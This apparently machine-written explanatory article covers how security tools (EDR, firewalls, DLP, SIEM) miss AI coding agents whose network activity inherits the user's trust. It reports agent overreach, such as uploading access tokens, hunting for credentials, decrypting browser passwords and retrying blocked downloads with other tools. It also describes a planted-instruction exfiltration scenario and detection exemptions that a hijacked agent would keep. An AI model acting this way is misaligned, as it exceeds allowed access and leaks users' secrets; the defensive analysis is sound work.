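# Detecting misbehaving AI agents whose network activity inherits the trust of the host

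## What an agent inherits from the computer it runs on

An AI agent is software that carries out a user's task by letting a language model choose actions. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a command, and a tool performs it. The result is added to the model's input, and the model proposes the next step. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent edits files, starts programs and contacts other computers, often on the user's laptop and under the user's account.

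Programmers were the first to use agents every day. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot now run on company laptops, and analysts, marketers and managers have begun to use similar tools. When these agents misbehave, they can be hard to detect, because most security tools check for an unknown program, an intruder's login or a forbidden destination, and a misbehaving agent may show none of these signs. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong place, the sender is an approved program, working for an authorised user, over a type of connection the company allows.

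### How an agent appears to the operating system

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, remotely or on the same machine, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. The definition covers both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. The paper is about agents that employees run without approval. Sanctioned agents, which the organisation has approved, are harder to deal with in one respect. The organisation already knows they are there, so finding one does not show whether it is misbehaving.

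Local agents run as ordinary processes, as Microsoft's Eitan Shteinberg points out in *The next frontier in endpoint security* (2026), and the operating system has no special category for them. An agent inside the code editor VS Code, for instance, runs in the editor's extension host, a process of Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript. When the agent runs a command, that process starts a shell, and the shell starts whatever the command names. Many agents also start helper programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and helpers on the same machine run with the user's permissions too. A process tree records which program started which. On a developer's machine, the agent's branches of the tree look much like the developer's own, because the agent and the developer both run the version-control program git, install packages and launch tests.

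### What the security tools record

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on the host, meaning the computer, virtual machine or server where the agent runs. It records processes, files and connections, and alerts on or blocks suspicious patterns. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* also lists configuration changes and file downloads among the data that EDR collects continuously. Mostly, the patterns that trigger an alert are ones that malware produces. Canale and Soulis give two classic examples, a document editor that starts a shell and a process that injects code into another.

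EDR is less thorough about recording file reads. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a May 2025 government guide to the logs a security team should collect first, lists three kinds of file event under EDR: failed unauthorised attempts to open a file, executions, and downloads. It does not list successful reads by authorised users. Microsoft's *DeviceFileEvents*, the reference page for file records in Defender, mentions creation and modification and groups the rest as "other file system events". The omission is understandable because programs open files constantly, but a password leak starts with a read.

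Vendors have started to add tools for identifying the agents on a computer. Shteinberg's June 2026 announcement describes a preview feature in Defender that discovers more than 20 types of local agent and shows the user, related processes and risky settings for each, such as automatic approval of commands. Defender's blocking of malicious agent activity initially covered Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. How often EDR raises alerts on harmless agent activity is a separate empirical question.

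A firewall stands between networks and allows or denies connections by rule. Rules on which outside destinations a host may contact are called egress control. A firewall log typically records the addresses at both ends, the time, the volume of data and whether the rule allowed the connection. It usually lacks the content, because nearly all such traffic is encrypted. It also usually doesn't identify the program that made the connection. Canale and Soulis note that the network shows an encrypted connection to a service but not which process on the laptop opened it. Some companies route web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again, and *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* recommends collecting the records of that inspection where it exists.

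Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect outgoing content for sensitive data such as card numbers, partly on the network and partly on the host. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists the activities one host-based product monitors: uploads to restricted cloud services, pasting into a browser, copying to the clipboard, to a USB stick or to a network share, printing, Bluetooth transfers and remote desktop sessions. People move documents in these ways, but a command-line program that opens its own encrypted connection fits none of them well. An administrator can put a program on a list of restricted apps so that the product detects its attempts to open protected files, but this is a poor option for a program the company wants its developers to use. The version of the documentation for Windows releases up to 22H2 includes .txt, .json and .config among the monitored file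 extensions, but not .env, which software projects commonly use to store passwords.

A SIEM (security information and event management system) can collect all these records from across the organisation and correlate them into alerts. According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, a well-configured SIEM also compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity, which is called anomaly detection. This requires a large amount of data. If the rules are too lax, a real incident produces no alert. The agency considers it more common for rules to be too strict, which produces so many false alarms that the security team stops reacting to them.

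A SIEM can correlate only the events that other tools record. If EDR did not log what the agent read and the firewall could not inspect the content of the traffic, the SIEM receives only a process name and a connection.

### Inherited trust

An agent's *inherited trust* consists of the permissions, software reputation and network access it gets from its user and its host. Each lets the agent pass a check that security tools would otherwise use to stop it.

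An agent's permissions come from the user. Shteinberg describes a ChatGPT desktop agent on a machine tied to a single Amazon cloud account. An analyst can trace a path from that account to file storage, an encryption key, virtual servers and another AI agent. The desktop agent has no cloud permissions of its own, Shteinberg writes, "but it inherits the account's". The agent got access to the encryption key through the login, without anyone deciding separately to grant it.

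An agent inherits the reputation of the software it runs inside. A digital signature on a program identifies its publisher, and security tools treat well-known signed programs with less suspicion. Canale and Soulis observe that an agent's signature identifies the publisher of node.exe or of the editor, not what the process is doing at the moment. The SIEM vendor Splunk has a detection rule, *Windows Cloud Sensitive File Read Access By Uncommon Process*, that looks for reads of the files where Microsoft's cloud tools keep their access tokens, which EDR tends to leave out. The rule is meant for unusual programs and lists familiar ones, including PowerShell and VS Code, that appear to be exempt. If they are, an agent that reads the token file from inside VS Code would not trigger the rule.

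An agent gets its network access from the host. A coding agent needs to reach its model provider, the sites that distribute software packages, and the company's own code and build servers, so the firewall allows these connections for the whole laptop. When the model runs remotely, the agent reads a file by sending its text to the provider as the model's next input. Large uploads of company material to the provider are therefore normal.

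Inherited trust resembles some older security problems, including credential theft. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of who may act for whom in systems where several agents pass work to one another, distinguishes between two threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a credential and replays it from somewhere else, so the defender can notice the new machine or location. In the other threat, planted content steers an agent that holds its authority legitimately: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The credential stays on the agent's usual machine, so the defender has no new machine or location to notice.

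A closer comparison is living off the land, in which an intruder misuses legitimate tools already on the machine instead of bringing in malware. The Australian guidance on SIEM systems describes this as hard to detect and recommends looking for scripts, commands and access attempts that are unusual in the environment. That advice works because an intruder's commands can stand out, as PowerShell would on an accountant's laptop at night. But a coding agent runs shell commands all day as part of its job, so any baseline of the machine will include them. The agent was also given access to the machine, so there was no break-in that might have left traces.

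An agent can also be compared to a human insider, an employee who abuses legitimate access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat" while it appears to function normally. The comparison is accurate about access but not about intent or blame. An insider knowingly ignores instructions, and investigators can identify the culprit from the name in the log. When an agent misbehaves, that name may belong to a developer who only asked for a bug fix. The same guidance describes a procurement agent whose misused privileges let an attacker change contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs "appear legitimate" because a trusted identity performed every action. Giving agents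 their own accounts would help investigators distinguish an agent's actions from a developer's, but it would not show whose instruction the agent was following.

### The confused deputy

That last question is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The company wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing file.

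Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for the file's directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then asks who was to blame and finds problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company added the licence. For Hardy the fundamental problem was that the compiler carried authority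 from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence it held, and had "no way to keep them apart", so it used the licence's authority to carry out the user's request.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so the trick would fail without anyone checking a name.

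A coding agent is in the compiler's position, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from the operating-system case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on a prompt. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, sub-agents and outside services instead of one machine. The hostile request arrives as text in a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas Hardy's user had to make an explicit request. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the job was read-only. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a sentence in an email caused the call.

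The remedy also works less well for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired while a language model is "inherently confusable". His reason is that a database can keep instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Hardy's compiler had separate places in its code for statistics and for debugging output, so attaching a capability to each would have worked, but a model has no equivalent boundary inside its prompt. On this view, designers should limit what a confused agent can do and accept that some confusion will remain.

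Writers do not all use the term in the same way, and the difference bears on what a permission check can catch. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrow definition. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

that is, when the user may not reach the resource, the agent may, and the agent reaches it on the user's behalf. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent has administrator access to the personnel database. In principle a system can catch this by checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

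That check does not catch an agent with inherited trust. The agent has the user's permissions, so the first half of the condition is never true. The condition is met only if the stranger who planted the text takes the user's place in it. The stranger is not allowed to read the file, but the agent is, and it reads the file for the stranger. However, access-control systems list only the developer as a party to the request, not the stranger.

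### Three causes of misbehaviour

A planted instruction is one of several reasons an agent might send data where it should not. Separating these causes matters because they call for different remedies, even when they leave identical logs.

*Prompt injection*, the case just described, is an attack in which the user is a victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a code repository or the output of a command, and the agent follows them.

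*Overreach* involves no attacker. The agent pursues the task it was given but goes further than the user would have approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic distinguishes an overeager agent, which understands the goal but takes too much initiative, from one that makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect. For a security team looking at logs from outside, both are overreach. Overreach also happens outside coding. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier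 than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either action.

In *deliberate misuse*, the user is the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider had no right to delete the logs, so the agent is also a confused deputy in the narrow sense. A developer who tells a coding agent to copy out files that the developer is already allowed to read doesn't need the agent to have any extra permissions.

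Anthropic also lists the possibility of a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which the company had not seen in practice when it introduced auto mode. Such an agent would inherit the same trust as any other.

### A password leaves the laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The agent reads the error messages and finds that the build cannot log in to the company's cloud storage. It opens a configuration file that contains the cloud password, then sends the file's contents over an encrypted connection.

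In case A, the file goes to the company's build server. The developer had asked the agent to update the server's settings, so nothing is wrong.

In Case B, the documentation for a software package that the project uses contains a planted instruction. It tells the agent to upload configuration files to the agent's own model provider, using an access key printed in the text. The provider is the approved one, but the key belongs to a stranger's account, so the files go to that account and the stranger can collect them.

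In case C, the agent fails to solve the problem and posts the error messages and the configuration file to a public paste site, where anyone can publish text, to get help with debugging. Anthropic describes a milder version from its incident log, in which an agent tried to share a script for debugging through GitHub's public snippet service.

In any of these cases, the developer may not have seen the command. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running most commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a second model decides whether to approve commands.

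The table shows what the tools would record for an approved agent with default logging, no decryption at a proxy and no rule against paste sites. The entries are expectations based on the tools' documented behaviour, not test results.

| Tool | A: build server, as asked | B: approved provider, stranger's account | C: public paste site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | The agent's process, any shell it started, a connection to an internal address | The same process, a connection to an address it contacts all day | The same process, a connection to the paste site and the lookup of its name |
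| Firewall and egress control | An allowed internal connection, or no entry if the traffic crosses no firewall | An allowed connection to an approved destination | An allowed connection to an outside website |
| Endpoint DLP | Probably no event | Probably no event | Probably no event |
| Anomaly detection | Close to normal | Close to normal, unless the volume jumps | A rare destination for this program |
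| SIEM | The entries above, with the developer's name | The entries above, with the developer's name | The entries above, with the developer's name and perhaps an alert |

The defender has the best chance in Case C because the destination differs. An egress rule blocking paste sites would stop it. But developers also visit these sites, and the defender could not tell from a connection alert whether a harmless error message or a password was sent.

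The EDR record also depends on how the agent sends the file. If the agent runs a command-line program such as curl, the record of recent commands may contain the destination, the file name and, in case B, the stranger's key. Someone who knew to compare that key with the company's own could catch the theft. If the agent uses a tool built into its own process, it starts no shell, so there is no command to record.

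The logs are least useful for telling cases apart when the destination is acceptable but the purpose is not. The GitHub token in Anthropic's incident log went to an internal machine, as the password does in case A, but nobody had asked for it. A developer who deliberately told the agent to post the password would leave the same entries as the overeager agent in case C. To tell such cases apart, an investigator needs the conversation between the developer and the agent, which none of the tools in the table collects by default.

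Case B is difficult for a more fundamental reason, which is that the agent cannot work without its connection to the model provider, where the stranger can read what it sends. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a modern version of Hardy's capabilities to agents, giving each one a narrow grant that limits where it may send data and that shrinks further when the agent delegates work. The paper proves that such grants can contain leaks to outside destinations they do not cover, which deals with case C. It also proves that if a destination is both authorised and observable by outsiders, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes can prevent a leak to it. A model provider that sells accounts to the public is such a destination.

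## What endpoint detection reports when agents work normally

Companies that have examined their own EDR alerts found tens of thousands about AI agents, nearly all triggered by ordinary work. This contradicts some security vendors' claim that EDR cannot detect agents. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026), for example, argues that traditional controls often miss agents, editor extensions and add-on skills. The article offers no detection data and introduces the company's own product for securing agents. Its argument is partly reasonable, because EDR was designed around executable programs, not the text files of instructions that can change an agent's behaviour.

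### How a behavioural rule matches an agent

A behavioural rule is a pattern that EDR software looks for in the events it records. Elastic, which sells EDR and SIEM software, publishes many of its rules. A simple one, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, raises an alert when a known agent starts with a command-line option that turns off its requests for approval. The rule recognises an agent by its program name, its folder or, for agents that run inside Node.js, a package name on the command line.

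Checking the program's own name is not enough to identify most agent activity, because the agent usually starts a shell that does the work. Other rules use the process tree. Elastic's data lists the ancestors of each process, and one rule from Elastic (2026) looks for a known agent among the ancestors of any process that has already triggered an alert. If at least two different kinds of alert trace back to the same agent, the rule raises another alert, which Elastic rates critical because the cause could be prompt injection or a malicious add-on.

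Both rules match form, and neither takes into account what the user asked for. A customer of the security vendor Rapid7 described this problem in a forum post titled *FP*, short for false positive. One of the customer's rules looked for wildcards in PowerShell commands, because attackers use them to disguise which command they are running. Claude Code ran "Get-Command python*" to find out which versions of Python were on the machine. The wildcard was an ordinary search term, but the rule raised a high-priority alert every time.

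### A week of alerts at Sophos

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, analyses seven days of data from June 2026. It covers the detection rules triggered on Windows machines by programs that AI agents had started, and sorts them by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some of the rules block an activity and others silently record it.

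Among the blocking rules, 56.2% of hits concerned credential access (attempts to get stored passwords and keys) and 28.8% concerned execution (suspicious ways of running code). Among the silent rules, 38.5% of hits concerned evasion and 34.0% concerned command and control (communication with a machine the attacker controls). Sophos attributes this mix to similarities between agents and attackers in their network calls, the programs they start and the way they write commands.

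These are percentages of machines, but Sophos doesn't give the total number of machines. The published shares for the three largest blocking categories could come from as few as 73 machines or from many more. Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering any rules, so the data shows which rules agents trigger but not how often a working agent triggers one.

The most common credential rule blocks programs that use Windows' Data Protection API to decrypt secrets saved in a browser. Windows encrypts these secrets under the user's account, so a program running as that user can request their decryption. Claude Code did this through GStack, a popular collection of add-on skills, while operating a browser. The skill started a helper program, which started Node.js, which then started PowerShell to make the request. Sophos considers this "almost certainly benign" but thinks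 the rule should have fired, because a password thief would use the same technique.

In another case, Claude Code shut down the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the contents of Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says this would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, python.org. It first used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also download files, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ten minutes later with several more variations. When those failed, it switched within three seconds to another Windows tool, bitsadmin, which a second rule blocked. Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now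 do it routinely.

Sophos could not resolve every case. In one, Cursor, an AI code editor, tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, which would have made the script run at each login. The file name suggested some kind of conversion program, but the analysts didn't have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose.

A longer investigation by Elastic ended in the same uncertainty. On a developer's Mac in July 2026, shells running under Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed startup entries to keep the tunnel running. Several detection rules fired. The developer may have asked the agent to publish a private dashboard and check that the login worked, or someone may have been setting up remote access for a malicious purpose. Elastic published both explanations,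 even though it had the commands, the process tree and the destinations.

EDR can also stop a real attack that arrives through an agent. SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, describes a case from 24 March 2026 in which Claude Code updated LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models, to a version that an attacker had altered. No human reviewed the update. When Python began to decode and run the hidden code, SentinelOne's software killed the process. Although this is the vendor's own account, it is good evidence against the strong claim that EDR is blind. It is weaker evidence about an agent that leaks data by ordinary means, because the software caught this attack by its typical malware behavior. In case B, the stranger used no malware to have the agent upload a password file to its usual model provider.

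### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

The largest published count comes from Intezer, whose software triages security alerts automatically. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. She sorted these by the activity that triggered them. The counts below are her percentages multiplied by 73,000.

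| Category | Share | Approximate number | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | A genuine installer for Claude's desktop app, flagged as ransomware |
| Risk | 5.8% | 4,230 | An agent running with its approval requests turned off |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email that uses an AI company's name |

Because of rounding, the number of real attacks could be anywhere from 11 to 18. Fishbein reports that none of them was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Her examples are mostly phishing: a fake invoice that mentioned a contract with Anthropic, an invitation to a "Gemini Ads" workspace from a domain that Google does not own, and an invitation to an OpenAI partner summit sent through Zoom's event service. None of these involved an AI agent, but the sample includes them because "AI-related" covers emails about AI as well as alerts that agents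 set off.

One example listed under real attacks is a poor fit for that category. Cursor started PowerShell, which used a known technique for copying a process's memory to extract passwords. Fishbein thinks the agent was probably trying to debug something. If so, the incident was overreach and belongs with the risks. The real attacks category has about 15 cases, so a few such decisions would change its total noticeably.

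Severity labels did not reliably indicate real threats. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict because a coding agent was using a standard Windows program to set up a shell. For most of the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of AI-related alerts were benign.

Intezer's system closed 81.7% of these alerts automatically, escalated 5.4% (about 3,940) to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It rated only 79.8% benign, so it must have closed at least about 1,400 alerts that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Fishbein does not explain what these were.

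The number of AI alerts is rising quickly, but by how much is unclear. Fishbein reports growth of 685% from February to June 2026, making June's figure nearly eight times February's. She applies the percentage first to AI's share of all alerts and later to the number of AI alerts, but these would grow equally only if total alerts stayed flat. Her closing section gives growth of "18-fold in six months" without reconciling the two figures. A longer period could explain the difference, since she chose February to June because reporting was stable then. The 685% figure is safer to use.

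### Agents that no longer ask for approval

Most of Intezer's risk category consists of agents that users started with a permission-bypass flag, a command-line option that lets an agent act without asking first. The flag is "--dangerously-skip-permissions" in Claude Code and "--yolo" in Codex and Google's Gemini tool. Anthropic tells users to choose this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't do damage. But many people use it on their everyday laptops because approving each command is tedious.

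Every use of the flag that Fishbein examined was legitimate development work. She still counts it as a risk, because if the agent meets a malicious instruction or package, it can act without asking anyone first. SentinelOne's case had this setup. Agents running with these flags were also Intezer's largest source of false positives. Security teams that treat the flag as a sign of an attack will nearly always be wrong, but they can use it to find the machines where an attack could do the most harm.

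Vendors rate the flag differently. Elastic's rule gives it medium severity and a risk score of 47. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* gives it a score of 20 and is off by default. When a customer enables the Splunk rule, it adds to a machine's risk record without creating an alert of its own.

The flag is also an unreliable sign of whether a human approved the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can turn on bypass mode in their personal settings file, without any flag appearing on the command line. Elastic's rule also matches a similar flag, "--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions", which only lets users switch to the mode later. In auto mode, now Claude Code's default for interactive sessions, the developer may never see a command, although no bypass flag is present.

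An administrator can disable bypass mode for the whole company through Anthropic's managed settings. Doing so is more dependable than looking for the flag, at least for Claude Code.

### What a sample of alerts leaves out

The zero is easy to overinterpret because Intezer's sample contains only events that triggered an alert. If an agent sent a password to a stranger without triggering one, the theft would be missing from the real attacks, and also from the 73,000 and the 16.9 million. This selection effect excludes the cases that matter most to the question. Reviewing more alerts would not help, because those cases never triggered one.

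Estimating how many attacks security tools miss requires a test with a known number of attacks. Picus, whose customers run simulated attacks on their own systems, publishes results from such tests. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* gives the 2026 averages: security tools logged 58% of the simulated attacks and raised an alert for 14%. SecurityBrief US adds that the tools prevented only 7% of attempts to exfiltrate data. The simulations did not involve AI agents, but they show how few attacks can trigger alerts, even when the techniques are known.

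A simple model shows what a zero can establish. Suppose that each theft has an independent probability *p* of raising an alert that someone recognises as a theft. The chance that *n* thefts raise no such alert is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Twenty thefts would all escape notice about 5% of the time if *p* is 14%, as in the Picus average, and about 82% of the time if *p* is 1%. Intezer's result is therefore decent evidence that its customers' agents did not commit many noisy thefts, but little evidence about quiet ones. Nothing in case B would likely raise an alert.

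The design of the agent also affects the sample. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* reports tests by DTEX, a company that sells monitoring for insider threats. Its sensor could not observe activity inside a container, a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can take instructions through messaging apps, left few traces because it could run directly on the host as one long-lived process that rarely started a shell. The Sophos and Intezer cases come largely from coding agents, which start shells constantly, so agents that work more quietly are probably underrepresented.

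Fishbein recommends running agents in containers or virtual machines. Isolation limits what an agent can reach and separates its actions from the user's, but it can also hide detail from the host's sensor. DTEX found that the net effect was sometimes positive, because the programs managing the container ran outside it and left a clear record.

### Did 91% of attacks leave no trace?

Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, states in the summary beneath the headline of a July 2026 press release that 91% of successful attacks on productivity agents "left no trace" (Straiker, 2026). Productivity agents are assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, that read a user's email, documents and calendar. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that a defender could expect to miss about nine in ten of these attacks.

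The body of the release makes a narrower claim about how the attacks worked. It says that 91% of the successful ones ended in "silent data exfiltration" and needed no jailbreak, phishing link or malware. Straiker's *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode*, a chapter of the underlying report, adds that there was "no SOC alert", meaning that the company's security operations centre received no warning. But the methodology chapter, Straiker's *How We Know This Is Real*, does not mention any EDR, SIEM or other monitoring running during the tests. If none was running, the absence of an alert is not evidence that the attacks can evade detection.

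The 91% figure covers only successful attacks, in a programme that favoured finding new kinds of attack over testing any one agent in depth. Straiker gives no sample size. The press release counts browser agents as productivity agents, but a separate table in the report puts data exfiltration at only 39% of successful attacks on browser agents, so the 91% cannot hold for them.

Straiker sells monitoring that it says blocks data exfiltration by productivity agents, so it benefits if customers believe their existing tools miss such exfiltration. The mechanism it describes is still plausible. An assistant with permission to send email and share documents can leak a file by doing either, and if the assistant runs on the provider's servers, EDR on the user's laptop has no process to record. The 91% figure supports the claim that most of Straiker's successful attacks took data without malware,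 but it does not measure how often security tools would have detected them.

### The cost of exempting agents

Fishbein's first recommendation is to tune the old rules that fire most often on routine agent work. The case for this is strong, because so many false alarms could hide a rare real theft. The usual method is an exemption, which makes a rule ignore activity from a known agent.

Each exemption extends the agent's inherited trust by letting it do things that would raise an alert if another program did them. Prompt injection does not change an agent's name or signature, so a hijacked agent keeps every exemption.

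The Rapid7 customer told the rule to ignore any command containing "claude-pwd-ps-", which begins the name of a temporary file mentioned in Claude Code's PowerShell commands. The customer considered also requiring that Claude Code had started the command, but decided that the text alone was enough. This exemption is so broad that any program can avoid the rule by including the text in its command, for instance in a comment. Also requiring Claude Code as the parent process would prevent that, but the rule would still ignore commands from a hijacked Claude Code, which adds the text automatically.

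Exemptions also tend to accumulate. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) alerts when an agent on a Mac contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. The first version exempted 69 domains or groups of domains, and by September 2026 Elastic had increased the number to 106. Each addition is reasonable, because agents need GitHub, Amazon's cloud and their model providers, but anyone can open an account on these services and receive data there. The exemptions would have covered GitHub's public snippet service, through which an agent tried to share a script in the incident from Anthropic's log, and the model provider in case B.

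In case C, where an agent posts a password to a public paste site, the rule might work, because the list does not include paste sites in general. However, the rule ignores any domain it has recorded in the past seven days. It also checks the name of the program that makes the connection. If the agent sent the file with curl, that name would be curl, which is not on the rule's list of agents.

Elastic's critical rule for alerts with an agent in their ancestry became narrower over the same period. In February 2026 Elastic excluded four kinds of detection from it. By late November the rule had nine exclusions and required two different detections under the same agent before it fired. The excluded detections still raise their own alerts, but a hijacked agent that does only one suspicious thing no longer triggers the critical alert.

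Sophos would adjust a rule if its only problem is that harmless agents now write commands the way attackers once did, as it had already done with a rule more than five years old that looked for a particular way of formatting text in PowerShell. It would keep a rule unchanged if the activity it detects is risky whoever starts it. Its examples include decrypting browser credentials, listing the contents of Credential Manager and writing to the startup folder.

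Repeated downloads are harder to classify. Sophos lists cycling through Windows' download tools among the activities that defenders have good reason to flag. The Hacker News, reporting on the same data, counts an agent's download retries as noise that a team can usually exempt, provided that the exemption depends on the parent process, the agent's working folder or the download site's reputation. The site's reputation is the most useful of these conditions, because a hijacked agent can meet the other two. If the exemption depends on reputation, Codex could download Python from python.org without an alert but would still trigger one if it tried an unknown server.

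Elastic suggests giving a lower risk score to rules that authorised activity sets off, which keeps the alerts out of the urgent queue but leaves them available to investigators. For credential rules, this is usually better than an exemption, because a missed theft can do serious harm.

Even if a team kept every credential rule, some passwords would not be covered. The rules that Sophos wants to keep protect places that a coding agent rarely needs to read, such as the browser's password store. In the example of the failing build, the password was in one of the project's own configuration files. Reading that file was part of the job in case A and the first step of the leak in cases B and C, so a rule that fired on it would fire in all three cases.

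## Why behaviour alone cannot tell an agent from ordinary software

The failing build illustrates a more general problem, which Canale and Soulis describe in detecting unapproved agents. They argue that a detector that looks only at a program's behaviour will sometimes confuse an agent with an ordinary script, however carefully someone tunes it. With one change, the argument also applies to approved agents that misbehave.

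### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis divide what a monitor can observe about a running program *p* into behaviour, β, and identity, ι. They write the program's footprint as a pair:

*x*(*p*) = (β(*p*), ι(*p*)).

Identity consists of strings that name software or a service, such as a product's file name, its publisher, a website's host name or an address range belonging to one provider. Behaviour is everything else: the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, duration, timing and volume of network connections. The names of generic components, such as python.exe or the Windows command shell cmd.exe, count as behaviour because they show what kind of work a process does, not which product it belongs to.

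Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

Any detector *f* that uses only β receives the same input for both twins, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or raises a false alarm about *b*. More training data would not help, because the two inputs would still be identical.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial. It follows from the definitions, so a critic has to argue that twins don't exist or don't matter. They construct some twins to show that they exist. One is a short Python script that passes commands to a shell and keeps a connection open to Anthropic's API, through which programs send requests to Anthropic's models. Replacing the API's address with that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, turns the script into ordinary automation, but it still runs the same shell and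 sends requests with the same timing.

Real programs are rarely exact twins, which makes it harder to show that twins matter, but near-twins of agents are common on a developer's machine. The command "npm install" downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. VS Code keeps connections open while its built-in terminal runs shells. A detector that checks only for a connection and a shell could not distinguish these programs from agents, though one that used timing and volume perhaps could.

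A connection to Anthropic shows that a program uses a model, but it isn't enough to identify an agent either, because a chat window makes the same connection and never runs a command. Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's open-source program for Windows, therefore checks both the service a program contacts and how the program behaves. It looks for a process that contacts a known model service and has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren. It also uses other evidence, such as configuration files and installed software.

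### The test on one laptop

The authors tested this in November 2026 on a single Windows 11 laptop, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads.

Most of the synthetic agents were scripts that contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and then sent a harmless command to a shell. The service rejected every request, so no language model chose any of the actions. The AI components were agent-related software that does not act on its own, such as a model client with no tools. The benign workloads were three twins of the synthetic agents, five developer tasks such as downloading packages or building a program, and a loop of git commands that an earlier version of Agent Detector had misclassified.

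Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with two behavioural rules. The *interpreter rule* flags an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, if it has an outgoing encrypted connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The *any-process rule* applies the same test to every program. They ran the full set of workloads five times with an ordinary user's rights and used the majority result for each workload.

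| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

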